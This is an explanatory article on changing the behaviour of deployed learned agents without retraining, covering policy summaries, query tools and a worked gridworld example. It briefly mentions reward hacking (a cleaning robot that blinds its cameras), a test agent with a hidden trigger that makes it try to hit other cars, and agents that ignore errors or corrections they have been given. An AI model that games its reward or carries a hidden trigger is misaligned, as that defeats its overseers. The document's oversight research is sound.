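# Correcting the behaviour of deployed learned agents without retraining them

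## What a deployed policy is and what counts as correcting it

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that repeatedly observes its surroundings and acts on them to carry out a task. Examples include a game-playing program, a robot arm, and a language model that books flights through a web browser. Developers usually train an agent rather than write out its behaviour by hand. Training produces a policy, which is a rule, usually a neural network, that picks an action in each situation. Developers then release the agent, and other people have to deal with how it behaves. Correcting a deployed agent without retraining means changing its behaviour while leaving the learned policy unchanged, or very nearly so.

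### The basic terms

The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from reward. At each time step, the agent is in a state, takes an action, receives a number called the reward, and arrives in a new state. The return is the sum of the rewards from now until the task ends, often with later rewards weighted slightly less. An action value is a forecast of the return if the agent takes a given action now and follows its policy from then on.

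Bista (2026), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, lists the usual letters: s for a state, a for an action, r for a reward, π for a policy, γ for the discount factor that shrinks later rewards, and V and Q for values. With these, the return from step t is

Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

and the action value Q(s, a) is the expected Gₜ when the agent is in s, takes a, and lets π choose every action after that. V(s) is the same forecast with π choosing the current action too. It is easy to skip over the clause about who chooses afterwards, but Q(s, a) depends on it: the same action in the same state can be worth a lot under one policy and nothing under another.

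The same terms apply to agents that don't play games. *What Can One Sentence Fix?* (Kwon, Ortega-Kral and colleagues, 2026) studies robots whose policy is a vision-language-action model, a network that takes in observations and a written instruction. Each action is seven numbers that control how the gripper moves, turns and closes. For a language-model agent, the state is roughly the text so far, including whatever its tools have returned, and an action is a message or a tool call. Many robots learn their policies by imitating human demonstrations, without an explicit reward, but they still have states and actions, and a user can still score what they do.

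### A gridworld with coloured balls

The example used below comes from *Assessing Policy Updates* (Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat, 2025), a study of how well people judge changes to an agent. The agent moves on a grid that holds blue, green and red balls, some lava and a goal tile. It has four actions: move forward, turn left, turn right and pick up. An episode ends at the goal or after 70 steps. The user's reward is 4 for a blue ball, 2 for a green one, −2 for a red one, −3 for entering lava and −0.1 for every step. Vᴴ(π) denotes the expected return of policy π under these weights, where H stands for the human.

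Solomon and colleagues trained six policies, each on a different set of weights. Suppose the released agent's policy, called the base policy, was learned from weights with the red and blue entries swapped, giving 4 for red and −2 for blue. The swap and the board below are made up for illustration. The agent faces a red ball in the next cell, and the goal is straight ahead, four cells beyond the ball. A blue ball lies three cells to the left, and there is lava immediately to the right. A ball blocks its cell until the agent picks it up, the rest of the floor is open, and γ is 1.

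The base policy picks up the red ball and walks five cells to the goal. That takes six steps, so the return is 4 − 0.6 = 3.4 under the training reward and −2 − 0.6 = −2.6 under the user's. The user would prefer the agent to turn left, fetch the blue ball and walk round to the goal, which takes thirteen steps and gives a return of 4 − 1.3 = 2.7 under the user's reward. On this one board, the released policy's return is therefore 5.3 lower for the user than that of the preferred route.

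| First action | What the base policy does next | Q by the training reward | Q by the user's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up | Walks to the goal | 3.4 | −2.6 |
| Forward (the ball blocks it) | Picks up red, walks to the goal | 3.3 | −2.7 |
| Turn left | Turns back, picks up red, walks to the goal | 3.2 | −2.8 |
| Turn right | Turns back, picks up red, walks to the goal | 3.2 | −2.8 |

In the last column, picking up the red ball is the best of the four first actions, even by the user's own weights. This is only because the base policy chooses every later action and will go back for the red ball whatever happens on this step.

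### Why a released policy disappoints

Sometimes the training reward was wrong by its designers' own standards. Training optimises a proxy that designers write down for what they want. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) calls a proxy misspecified if it fails to rank outcomes in the same order as the true objective. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) repeats the well-known example of a cleaning robot that is rewarded for not seeing any mess and can earn the reward by shutting its cameras. Proxies are often rough. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) collected accounts of how researchers set rewards for driving agents. In all eight publications whose authors described the process, they had adjusted the reward by trial and error until the learned policy satisfied them. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) argue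 in *Inverse Reward Design* that a designed reward should be treated as evidence of what the designer wanted, given the training scenarios they had in mind. In other scenarios, the reward may favour behaviour the designer did not want.

In other cases the reward was fine and the environment changed. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) altered camera angles, starting positions, lighting and other details in LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated manipulation tasks for robots, and found that success could drop from 95% to below 30% under modest changes. A newer policy in *RoboSeed* (2026) is much more robust, succeeding 96.75% of the time on the standard tasks and 80.03% across 10,030 altered variants. Its success rate is 94.92% under new lighting, but only 65.67% when the camera is different and 60.77% when the robot's starting position is different. Video games also change. Valve releases a new version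 of Dota 2 every few months, and according to *AI in Human-computer Gaming* (2021) each one degraded the trained model behind OpenAI Five, OpenAI's Dota-playing system.

Sometimes nothing is broken, but the user wants something different. *Diagnosis, Feedback, Adaptation* (Peng, Netanyahu and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a robot that learned to fetch apples and now serves someone who would be happy with any fruit. The paper calls this a reward shift, and it calls a change in what the robot encounters a state shift. An observer can find it hard to tell the two apart. In the paper's main example, a home robot that has only handled ceramic and metal mugs crashes when its owner asks for a glass one. The right correction depends on how the owner thinks of the glass one, which no amount of factory data can show. If the owner counts it as a mug, the robot should handle it like the others,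 but if the owner thinks of it as a cup, the material matters to the task and the robot should not simply carry over what it does with mugs.

Seeing the agent pick up a red ball in one gridworld episode would not reveal the cause either. A designer may have typed the weights in the wrong order, the light in this room may make blue balls look red to the camera, or the designers may have wanted red balls when this user does not. A typing error needs a fix for every customer, the lighting problem needs a new lamp, and the difference in taste needs a change that affects only this user. From here on, we assume the designers wanted red balls.

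### What retraining takes

Retraining means running a learning procedure that can change any of the base policy's parameters, using new data or a new reward. In the gridworld this takes little effort, since it only requires putting in the user's weights and training again. Elsewhere it requires what *Teach and Grow* (Nie, Liu and Wang, 2026) calls the retraining tax, which consists of collecting new data, running another optimisation, and checking the result against everything the policy could already do. The checking is necessary because a policy stores all its skills in the same parameters. A repair for one unfamiliar bowl spreads through those parameters, so nobody can isolate it and test it separately.

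In *CSO* (2026), further training of one robot policy on five tasks took 21.5 hours of robot time but only 7 hours of GPU time. Besides routinely resetting the scene, people had to step in 127 times when the robot left its workspace or triggered a safety stop. Training OpenAI Five was a much larger effort that took ten months, according to *Reincarnating Reinforcement Learning* (2022). OpenAI later trained a new copy from scratch in the final version of the environment, using about 20% of the original resources, and the copy won over 98% of its games against the original, according to *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019). Retraining can therefore work very well for those with enough resources, but a player does not have even a fifth of what OpenAI Five required.

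The user also lacks the authority to retrain the agent. *Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, a survey by Retzlaff, Das and colleagues (2024), assigns developers the decision whether a deployed agent keeps a fixed policy, continues learning or is retrained. Customers and end users decide where and how to use it. According to Peng and colleagues, a home user who wanted to retrain a robot by reinforcement learning would have to be an expert at designing rewards, and recording enough varied demonstrations would take too long.

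The provider of a hosted language model can stop customers from training it at all. OpenAI is winding down self-serve fine-tuning, which lets customers train its models further on their own examples. Organisations that had never used it have been unable to start since 7 May 2026, and the remaining active customers will be unable to start new training jobs from 6 January 2027. Models they have already tuned will keep running until OpenAI retires their base models.

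Some work tries to let users retrain a policy themselves. In *RoboPocket* (2026), a person uses a phone to probe a robot policy and record corrective demonstrations, and a server fine-tunes the policy as they arrive. However quick and convenient, this is still retraining in the sense used here, and it still risks making the policy forget what it learned earlier. To limit forgetting, half of every training batch comes from the original demonstrations.

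### What a correction changes

The cleanest way to tell corrections apart is to ask which part of the system is different afterwards. Write the released system as

a = g(s, πₖ(s, x)).

Here x is any input the user can set besides the state, such as an instruction; k indicates which policy is running, if there are several; and g maps the policy's output to the action the agent carries out. On release, g usually passes the output through unchanged. A correction without retraining changes g, k or x, but not the parameters of πₖ. Nie and colleagues apply an equally strict test to their own robot system, requiring its weights to be identical before and after a new task, with no fine-tuning or gradient steps in between.

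The smallest correction replaces one action, as when a person briefly takes the controls. A more lasting one adds a component around the policy. In the robot system of *Does a Learned Corrector Beat a Simple Retreat?* (2026), a monitor detects that the arm has stalled and a separate corrector moves it, while the policy stays frozen. A user can also change the input, for example by rewording an instruction, or switch to another policy. In a study by Solomon and colleagues, a program compared the participant's corrections with a bank of ready-trained policies and proposed the policy that agreed with most of the corrections.

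Written rules deserve a category of their own, though they have no single place in the formula. *Challenges in Human-Agent Communication* (Bansal, Vaughan and colleagues, 2024) raises the concern that shopping agents may spend money in ways their users never intended. "Ask me before you pay" is a rule against that. If the language model reads the rule along with its task, the rule is part of x, and the model may misread or ignore it. If a program intercepts payments, the rule is part of g. In both cases a person can read, change and delete the rule, which they can't do with a weight in a network.

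Changing a few parameters falls on the border between correction and retraining. It leaves most of the base policy unchanged, but it edits parameters that every skill shares, so it can alter actions in states that nobody checked. There is no agreement on how small an edit must be to not count as retraining.

### How long it lasts and where it applies

Two corrections of the same kind can have very different effects, so it helps to ask how long each one lasts and what its scope is, meaning the situations in which it takes effect.

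The first way corrections differ is in how long they last. The gridworld user sees the agent about to pick up the red ball and presses "turn left", which overrides the base policy for one step. The base policy then resumes control, turns the agent round and picks up the red ball anyway. Although the user chose the right direction, the episode scores −2.8 by the user's weights, compared with −2.6 without the override. To get the 2.7 from the blue ball, the user must keep control until the agent has left the red ball behind, or find a correction that persists.

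In the method of Kwon and colleagues, a correction acts only briefly within an episode but remains available for later ones. A person watches a robot fail and writes one sentence, which a language model turns into a small bias that the system adds to the frozen policy's actions during a short window. For a robot that got stuck while putting a bowl in a drawer, the correction was a stronger downward movement in the first half second, after which the policy acted alone. The system stores the correction and can replay it on later attempts at the same task. The policy itself does not change, and a new task or a new camera position needs a new sentence.

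Even a single task can be too wide a scope for a correction. Kwon and colleagues replayed one such correction, for putting a mug in a microwave, on all 50 episodes of its task, including those in which the policy had succeeded without help. It fixed 5 of the 9 failures but caused 8 of the 41 successes to fail. Those 8 new failures are regressions, meaning behaviour that a fix has made worse.

A correction's scope also includes which users it applies to. *Who Taught the Robot That?* (2026) studies whether one user's influence can be removed from a robot that keeps learning while several users correct it. When users only partly correct the robot's motion, none of the removal methods tested recovers the policy the robot would have had without that user, because the other users' recorded corrections include the robot's own action, which already reflected the first user's habit. A correction kept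 outside the policy avoids this problem, since the operator can switch it on for one user and off for the next.

For the gridworld the possibilities look like this:

| What changes | Example | How long it lasts | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| One action | The user presses "turn left" | One step | This state, this once |
| A component around the policy | A filter refuses "pick up" in front of a red ball | Until someone removes it | Every state with a red ball in front |
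| The choice of policy | The user switches to a policy trained on other weights | Until the next switch | Every state |
| A written rule | "Leave the red balls", for an agent that reads text | Until someone deletes it | Wherever the agent applies the rule |
| A few parameters | An edit that makes "pick up" less likely near red | Until someone reverses it | Red balls by intention; otherwise unknown until tested |

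The scope of the filter in the second row can be stated exactly and matches what the user asked for, but the filter can still do harm. Suppose the agent is in a corridor one cell wide, with the red ball in front of it and the goal four cells beyond. The unfiltered policy picks up the ball and reaches the goal, which scores −2.6 for the user. The filtered agent can never get past the ball, so the episode runs for all 70 steps and scores −7.0.

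## How users summarise and question an agent's behaviour

Watching one episode shows a user what the agent did on one board, which is not enough to choose the scope of a correction. In the corridor, the filter on red balls did harm in a place the user may never have seen. Watching more episodes helps, but it takes a long time, and most of what an agent does is uneventful. A policy summary is a short selection or description of an agent's behaviour, meant to help a person understand its policy in less time.

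### Choosing clips by importance

Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, compare the problem to sports scouting, where agencies cut a player's games down to a short video. Their algorithm, also called HIGHLIGHTS, gives each state a number, its importance:

I(s) = maxₐ Q(s, a) − minₐ Q(s, a)

A state's importance is the gap between the values of the best and worst actions in that state. Amir and Amir illustrate this with driving. Which turn a driver takes in a city hardly matters if the next one leads to a similar arrival time, but a driver who misses a motorway exit may lose a lot of time.

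The algorithm runs the agent in simulation, 50 times in the experiments, and computes the importance I(s) of the state at every step from the agent's own action values. It keeps a list of the five most important states so far. New states are added until the list is full, and after that a state replaces the least important one on the list only if it is more important. The user then watches five clips, one for each state on the final list. Each clip shows 40 consecutive states, ten of which come after the important one, because a single frame means little to a viewer. After picking a state, the algorithm skips the next 50 so that the clips don't overlap.

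One weakness is that the most important moments may all look alike. Amir and Amir therefore tried a variant, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, which changes a single comparison. A new state can replace only the state on the list that it most resembles, and only if the new state is more important. Someone has to supply a measure of how similar two states are.

### Why the summary leaves out the red ball

For the gridworld agent that learned to like red balls, the table in the previous section gave exact action values, but a trained agent has only a network's estimates of them. Suppose, using made-up figures, that beside lava these estimates run from 3.0 for the safest action to −3.0 for stepping in, so that I = 3.0 − (−3.0) = 6.0. In front of a red ball, they run from 3.1 for picking it up to 2.6 for the worst alternative, so that I = 0.5. If the agent passes lava often enough in its 50 runs, all five clips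 will show it successfully avoiding lava. The user will see a careful agent, and won't see the state in which it does what they dislike unless a red ball happens to lie within a few steps of the lava.

The gap at the red ball is small because a different first action only delays the pick-up, as in the previous section's table. The exact gap on that board was even smaller, at 3.4 − 3.2 = 0.2.

Computing importance from the user's reward instead of the training reward doesn't help. By the user's weights, the gap on that board is again 0.2, even though the released policy falls 5.3 short of the route the user preferred. Importance measures how much one action matters if the policy then carries on as before, so a bad behaviour that the policy returns to at the next opportunity will score low whichever reward is used.

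With the diversity variant, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, whether the user sees the red-ball fault can depend on the order in which the agent meets states in simulation. Suppose the list has room for three states and holds two lava states, with importance 6.0 and 5.8, and a red ball at 0.5 that was added early. When the agent meets a new lava state at 5.9, plain HIGHLIGHTS drops the red ball. HIGHLIGHTS-DIV compares the new state with the lava state it most resembles, say the one at 5.8, and replaces that one, so the red ball stays. But if the list had already filled with lava states before the agent met its first red ball, the ball's importance of 0.5 would have been too low to replace one.

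The agent's estimates can also be wrong. If the network never learned that lava carries a penalty, its estimates beside lava will be nearly equal, and the summary will leave out lava even though the agent keeps walking into it. Amir and Amir acknowledge that a poor agent may fail to recognise states that people would consider important, and they suggest combining the importance scores of several agents. They also point out that the formula makes less sense when an agent has many possible actions, because the worst may be one that no agent would ever consider.

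### Whether the clips helped people judge an agent

Amir and Amir tested their summaries on three agents that played a Pac-Man game. The agents had trained for 200, 400 and 2,000 episodes and scored 2,262, 2,732 and 3,826 points on average. Forty crowdworkers watched summaries of two agents at a time and chose which agent should play on their behalf, earning a ten-cent bonus for each correct choice. Each summary showed clips chosen by HIGHLIGHTS, clips chosen at random, or the first clips of the agent's play.

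The odds of a correct choice were about 12 times higher with HIGHLIGHTS than with the first clips, and 2.4 times higher than with random clips. The advantage over random clips was statistically significant only for the agents trained for 400 and 2,000 episodes. The first clips were particularly misleading for the pair that should have been easiest to compare, the agents trained for 200 and 2,000 episodes. Amir and Amir suspect that the best agent took more risks early in the game and so looked reckless.

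In a second experiment, 48 people compared the two versions of the algorithm. For the closest pair of agents, the odds of a correct choice were 4.2 times higher with the diversity variant than with plain HIGHLIGHTS. The two versions did not differ significantly for the other pairs. When people explained their choices for the closest pair, they often mentioned that the diversity variant's summary of the weaker agent included a clip in which a ghost caught Pac-Man.

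People's confidence was a poor indicator of how well they had chosen. In the first experiment, they judged the middle pair more accurately with HIGHLIGHTS than with random clips, but were no more confident. Amir and Amir attribute this to viewers not knowing what a short summary has left out.

These are good results for choosing between agents, but correcting an agent is a different task. Neither experiment required anyone to find a particular fault in one agent, and a person can pick the better of two players without noticing any specific mistake. Even for comparing agents, separate summaries may not be the best tool. *I Don't Think So* (2021) instead summarises where two policies disagree.

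### Summaries that fit the viewer

Any summary leaves out most states, so the viewer has to guess what the agent does in the rest. Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization*, make that guess part of the definition. They look for the set T of k state–action pairs that maximises

ρ(π̂(T, M), π*)

where π* is the agent's actual policy, M is a model of how the viewer generalises, π̂(T, M) is the policy that such a viewer would infer from T, and ρ measures how similar the two policies are.

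Researchers have tried two models of the viewer, the person who sees examples of the agent's behaviour. In the first, inverse reinforcement learning, the viewer infers what reward would explain the agent's behaviour and predicts that the agent will pursue it. In the second, imitation, the viewer expects the agent to repeat what it did in the most similar example, without inferring a goal. If both viewers see the agent walk past a blue ball to reach a red one, the first concludes that red is worth more to the agent than blue and can apply this to boards that look quite different, while the second learns only about boards that look like this one.

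The two viewers therefore need different examples. For the viewer who reasons about goals, each example rules out some possible rewards. If the agent takes four extra steps to get a red ball, with a penalty of 0.1 per step, a red ball must be worth at least 0.4 to it. A ten-step detour raises that minimum to 1.0 and makes the first example redundant. The algorithm for this viewer keeps adding examples until they rule out every reward that the full policy would rule out, or until it reaches the length limit. For the imitating viewer, the algorithm adds the example that leaves the viewer making the fewest wrong predictions about the remaining states.

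Simulated viewers usually predicted an agent's actions much more accurately when the summary was designed for the way they made predictions. On the nine gridworld states that Lage and colleagues later used to test people, a simulated viewer that reasoned about the agent's goals predicted all nine actions correctly from the summary designed for it, but only two from the summary designed for a viewer that imitated the agent.

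The results with people were less clear. Lage and colleagues gave 147 participants a summary and asked them to predict the agent's action in nine new states. One group saw an agent that chose drug treatments in a simulation of HIV, with the names of the disease and the drugs disguised. In this group, 78% described comparing each case with the examples. The group's predictions were right 45% of the time with the imitation summary and 33% with the other summary, compared with 25% for guessing. In the gridworld, 27% of participants described reasoning about goals and 15% described comparing examples, while the other descriptions were too vague to classify. Accuracy was about the same with either summary, at 38% and 37%, compared with 20% for guessing. Participants who reasoned about goals got 66% right, and those who compared examples got 27%, but there were only 20 people in the first group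 and 11 in the second. Participants also chose their own way of reasoning, so those who reasoned about goals may have understood the task better.

Even within one gridworld, people generalised in different ways, and Lage and colleagues argue for involving the viewer in making the summary. Personalised summaries, such as those made by the 2024 method PPS, aim to fit the individual user. This could help correct a user's wrong beliefs about the policy. For example, a system could ask the gridworld user, before showing any clips, what the agent will do when it comes to a red ball. If the user answers "walk round it", a clip of the agent picking up the ball would correct that belief, regardless of the clip's importance score of 0.5. However, the system would still have to ask about red balls, and a user will answer only a limited number of questions.

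### Written summaries

Viewers of clips have to work out the pattern in an agent's behaviour themselves. In *From Actions to Words*, Admoni, Hallak and colleagues (2026) use a large language model to do this. Their system, SySLLM, first runs the agent and keeps a log in plain English. A captioner turns each action and observation into a sentence, for example that the agent is facing a locked door with a key to its left. In the gridworld experiments, the captioner was a set of hand-written rules, and the log covered 50 episodes and included the reward.

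The language model then receives the log, a description of the environment and instructions for writing the summary. If the log is too long to read at once, the system splits it, has the model summarise each part, and then has it summarise the summaries. The model's answer varies from one attempt to the next, so the system collects several. *SySLLM* (Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir, 2025) describes an earlier version that collected ten. The system converts each answer into a vector that represents its meaning, averages the vectors, and ranks the answers by their distance from that average. It keeps the fifth closest. Answers near the average tend to be very general, while those further away contain more details from particular situations.

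One agent could see only a 3 × 3 patch of the grid. The summary described its right-wall method, in which the agent goes forward until something blocks it and then turns. A viewer might need to watch many clips to notice this method.

This method would probably reveal our agent's habit of picking up red balls better than HIGHLIGHTS would, because the language model is instructed to look for recurring patterns. But the summary might not present the habit as a fault. If the log contains the training reward, the total rises by 3.9 every time the agent picks up a red ball, so the language model would likely describe the agent as an efficient collector of red balls. For the summary to identify the habit as a fault, someone would have to put the user's preferences into the prompt.

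To check accuracy, Admoni and colleagues had six graduate students with experience in reinforcement learning watch two minutes of video of each agent and write their own summaries. With partial matches counted as half, the SySLLM summaries covered 84% of the students' points, and the students accepted 84% of SySLLM's. Coverage was lowest, at 69%, for an agent that had learned to fetch a key and unlock a door efficiently. All the students rejected the claim that an agent frequently checked for walls in its path and in adjacent tiles.

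The user study compared SySLLM's written summaries with videos from HIGHLIGHTS-DIV. After exclusions, 192 participants watched two minutes of an agent's behaviour, rated both kinds of summary, and said which was better; 75.5% chose the written one. In a second task, each participant got only one kind of summary and had to match it to the right agent, choosing from three short videos. They did this for three different agents. Participants did better than chance with both kinds of summary, and there was no significant difference in accuracy between the two. For the agent with the 3 × 3 view, people who had read the text were significantly more confident, though not significantly more accurate. The 75.5% preference is therefore good evidence that people like written summaries, but not that the summaries help them understand the agent better.

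Some participants liked the text because it gave reasons. One had noticed the agent turning random corners in the video and wrote, "The summary explains why." But the language model had access only to a log of observations, actions and rewards, not to the agent's internals, so any reason it gave was a guess. Admoni (2026), in *Faithful Language-Based Explanations for Decision-Making Agents*, warns that an explanation can be fluent and persuasive without reflecting what drives the decisions, and can leave people with a false sense of understanding. Admoni also plans to have a language model rank the candidate actions of a fixed policy, so that the same component would both explain the agent's behaviour and correct it.

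Admoni and colleagues (2025) published a full summary of the agent that fetches the key efficiently, and it shows how hard such errors are to spot. The summary gives the average length of a successful episode as 15 to 25 steps, which fits the measured average of 20.25 over all episodes. It also mentions 70 episodes, although the log had only 50; the prompt gave 70 as the maximum number of steps in an episode. More seriously, it describes the agent's range of vision as limited and includes a suggestion to expand it, although this agent could see every cell within a 180-degree field in front of it. The prompt included an instruction to work out the agent's field of vision, and the language model produced an answer. A developer who acted on that answer would be fixing a problem the agent didn't have, and nothing in the summary distinguishes this claim from the correct one about episode length.

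### Asking for particular clips

None of these methods lets the user choose what to see. A user who already suspects something about the agent would rather ask about it. *ASQ-IT* (Amitai, Amir and Avni, 2025) presents a system that lets the user describe a situation and returns clips of the agent in it.

Before a user asks anything, ASQ-IT records the agent in simulation, and a program labels every frame with the statements that are true of it, which Amitai and colleagues call predicates. In their driving simulation, "lane-1" is true when the agent's car is in the top lane, and "behind" is true when another car is ahead of it in the same lane. A domain expert chooses the predicates and defines them once, in code. Predicates can also refer to the action the agent chooses. ASQ-IT doesn't need action values or access to the network, so it works on agents that HIGHLIGHTS cannot summarise.

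Amitai and colleagues first let people type requests in their own words. Some were like "The Frog takes time before jumping on a log", which a program can't check until somebody decides how long "takes time" is. The final version instead has drop-down menus, where the user chooses how the clip should start and end and, optionally, a constraint on what happens in between.

The system translates these choices into a formula in linear temporal logic over finite traces, a formal language for describing how things change over a sequence that comes to an end. Besides "and" (∧) and "not" (¬), it has operators for time: X for "in the next frame", F for "eventually", G for "always" and U for "until". Suppose a user wants clips that start in lane 1 behind another car and end in lane 4, with the agent no longer behind a car at some point along the way. The formula is

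(lane-1 ∧ behind) ∧ F ¬behind ∧ F G lane-4

The part in brackets has to be true in the first frame. F ¬behind requires at least one frame in which the agent isn't behind a car. F G lane-4 means that from some frame onwards the agent is always in lane 4, and since the clip ends, this just means that it is in lane 4 in the last frame. Here are two made-up clips to try it on:

| Frame | Clip A | Clip B |
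|---|---|---|
| 1 | lane 1, behind | lane 1, behind |
| 2 | lane 2, behind | lane 2, behind |
| 3 | lane 3 | lane 3, behind |
| 4 | lane 4 | lane 4, behind |

Clip A matches. Clip B doesn't, because the agent is behind a car the whole time. If the user switches the constraint from "changes" to "stays constant", the formula becomes

(lane-1 ∧ behind) ∧ X(behind U lane-4)

and now clip B matches and clip A doesn't.

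The system finds matching clips by turning the formula into an automaton, a simple machine that reads a recording frame by frame and stops when it finds a match. It reads forwards to find where a clip ends, then backwards to find where it starts. Building the automaton took a little over one second, and the search took about 0.2 seconds on average.

In the gridworld, a user who suspects something about how the agent treats red balls could ask for clips that start with "red ball ahead" and "pick up", and the system would return them immediately. It is more useful to ask for "red ball ahead" and not "pick up". If the recordings contain plenty of red balls and that query returns nothing, the agent picked up the ball every time it had a red one ahead in those recordings. A query about red balls in corridors could also have warned the user about the filter.

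The system can answer a question about corridors only if someone has defined a predicate for them and the agent came across one while the system was recording. An empty result can mean that the agent never does something, or that the situation never arose. The choice of predicates also limited participants in the driving simulation, who wanted to specify the agent's speed and its distance from other cars but found neither in the menus.

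### Whether people could use the queries

The first study of ASQ-IT tested whether ordinary people could understand it. Forty people took part, and Amitai and colleagues excluded two who had finished suspiciously fast. After about ten minutes of training, participants answered six multiple-choice questions, each with four options, in which they matched queries to clips or written descriptions. They did better than chance on all six and got about 90% right on four of them. Around 90% of the wrong answers came from confusing being behind a car with being in front of one, or from misunderstanding what the constraint did. Participants generally rated the system as effective but were neutral about its efficiency, and several asked for fewer options.

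A second study tested whether queries help people find a fault. Amitai and colleagues built an agent that drove normally until it was in lane 2 and directly above another car on the screen. A different policy then took over and tried to hit other cars. Thirteen graduate students who had taken a course in AI or machine learning had to work out what triggered the switch. Eight used ASQ-IT, and five could page through 40 clips that HIGHLIGHTS-DIV had selected. Everyone first watched two clips of the fault and proposed triggers, then used their system to check their proposals. A final answer earned 3 points if it gave the exact trigger and 1 point if it was partly right.

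One ASQ-IT user thought the trigger was either being above a car in lane 2 or being above a car in any lane. The user asked for clips of each, then thought of a third possibility, that lane 2 alone was the trigger, and ruled it out with another query before settling on the correct answer. HIGHLIGHTS users couldn't choose which clips to see, and one complained that seeing the same behaviour repeatedly was no use for refuting a hypothesis.

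| | ASQ-IT (8 people) | HIGHLIGHTS-DIV (5 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Average score before checking | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Average score after checking | 1.9 | 1.4 |
| Exactly right at the end | 4 | 1 |
| Average number of clips watched while checking | 30 | 47 |

The HIGHLIGHTS users got worse. Three of the five had the right trigger among their initial ideas, then dropped it for a more general answer that was only partly right.

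These scores should not carry much weight. The groups were tiny and started from different levels, so the ASQ-IT users had more room to improve and the HIGHLIGHTS users had further to fall. The paper's first author also sat with every participant. The study does show convincingly how people worked. Six of the eight ASQ-IT users revised their ideas after seeing clips, compared with one of the five HIGHLIGHTS users, as one would expect if only the ASQ-IT users could search for counterexamples.

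All thirteen participants knew there was a fault and had seen it happen twice before they started checking. Amitai and colleagues imagine that users would first use HIGHLIGHTS to get a general impression of an agent, then ASQ-IT to explore specific behaviour. This would not work very well for the gridworld user, because five clips of an agent avoiding lava give the user no reason to ask about red balls. The user would have to notice the problem some other way, most likely by watching the agent pick up a red ball.

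## Why seeing a fault does not correct it

Suppose the gridworld user has seen the agent pick up a red ball and has learned from the recordings that it does so every time. The agent will still pick up the red ball on the next board that has one. Research on explaining agents often stops once the user understands the fault. When Amitai and colleagues tested ASQ-IT on a faulty agent, participants had to identify the trigger and describe how the behaviour changed, but they did not have to repair the agent.

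### The argument from inspection to correction

The reasoning behind this section's title goes as follows:

1. A policy summary reports behaviour.
2. A fault is a mismatch between the agent's behaviour and what the user wants.
3. Removing the fault requires a channel that carries the user's wish to the agent, and a rule for how far the wish applies.
4. A summary supplies neither the channel nor the rule.

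A user who has only a summary can accept the fault, avoid the situations in which it appears, or take over from the agent. On the open board used earlier, accepting the fault gives the user a score of −2.6. Avoiding it by not running the agent on boards with red balls scores 0 and leaves the blue ball uncollected. Taking over can score 2.7, but the user then has to do the agent's job on this board and again on the next.

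### Testing the premises

A summary generally describes an agent's behaviour. Bansal and colleagues list twelve problems of communication between people and agents, separating what the agent must convey to the user from what the user must convey to the agent. The first group includes explaining what the agent can do, and the second includes telling it what to do differently next time. Solving one of these problems does not solve the other.

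The claim that a fault is a mismatch needs qualifying, because a mismatch can disappear when either side changes. Bansal and colleagues describe a shopping agent that buys what looks like an overpriced part because it has information that the cheaper one won't work for the user. If the user was missing only that information, an explanation settles the complaint and the agent can stay as it is. But the agent has also ignored the user's budget, and no explanation will fix that. The red ball is like the budget, because the user understands what the agent does and still doesn't want it.

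Removing a fault does not always require a channel to the agent. If bad lighting made blue balls look red to the camera, a new lamp would fix the behaviour. The user could also clear the red balls off the floor before starting the agent, although this avoids the fault rather than removing it. Only people who control the agent's surroundings can use these remedies.

Being able to give an agent feedback does not guarantee that its behaviour will change. In *Characterizing Unintended Consequences in Human-GUI Agent Collaboration for Web Browsing* (2025), users of web-browsing agents reported that an agent would often recognise an error and carry on regardless, or get stuck in a loop. These users could type whatever they liked, and some ended up describing in great detail where things were on the screen. *TellOnce* (2026) describes a similar problem with coding agents, which may repeat behaviour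 that a user has already corrected, even when the agent has access to the earlier feedback.

Without a rule about how far a user's wish applies, an agent can correct one fault and introduce another. In another example from Bansal and colleagues, a user asks an agent for a program that sorts customer orders by date and removes the orders of non-preferred customers. The program wrongly drops some preferred customers whose names contain special characters. The user points this out, and the next version handles the names correctly but no longer sorts the orders properly. The user had complained only about the names and hadn't thought to say that the sorting should stay as it was.

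The remaining claim is that a summary supplies neither a channel nor a rule. This is clearly true of video clips, since Lage and colleagues found that viewers generalise from them in different ways. ASQ-IT comes closer, because a query for "red ball ahead" and "pick up" selects an exact set of situations, which a developer could reuse as the scope of a filter. But ASQ-IT only runs the query on recordings, and it has no field for entering what the agent should do instead.

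Even an exact description of where the fault occurs may be the wrong scope for the correction. The query would also match the corridor, where the filter on red balls left the agent stuck. The user has to decide where to make exceptions, which can't be determined from the recordings.

### What summaries are still good for

The best reply to the argument is that many users only need to know which agent to use and when to rely on it, not to change it. Summaries help with both. People who watched HIGHLIGHTS clips chose the better Pac-Man player more often.

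*Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States* (2018) describes how a summary of an agent's behaviour in critical states, where the choice of action matters a lot, could help a user decide when to take over. Before using the agent, the user watches what it does in the states its policy treats as critical, and approves that behaviour. During use, the user can ignore any state they don't consider critical. If they consider a state critical and have already approved the agent's behaviour there, they should leave the agent alone. If they consider it critical but it was not among the states they watched, the policy doesn't treat it as critical, and they should take control immediately.

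This advice works for the red ball even though the agent's estimates give it an importance of only 0.5. The user cares about red balls, did not see one among the critical states, and so takes over. But the advice works only if the user has seen all the policy's critical states, not just a selection of five.

Choosing between agents can be a correction in the sense defined earlier, if the user can switch policies after release. With a set of policies like that of Solomon and colleagues, a user could watch summaries and switch to one that leaves red balls alone. The set of policies provides the channel for the correction, and the summaries help the user choose. The user would also get whatever the new policy does around lava and green balls.

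Switching to another policy or taking over doesn't solve the problem for someone who likes everything about an agent except one habit. The other available policies may all be worse in other respects. Knowing exactly when to take over doesn't remove the habit, so the user has to do it every time the habit appears.

### What Article 14 requires

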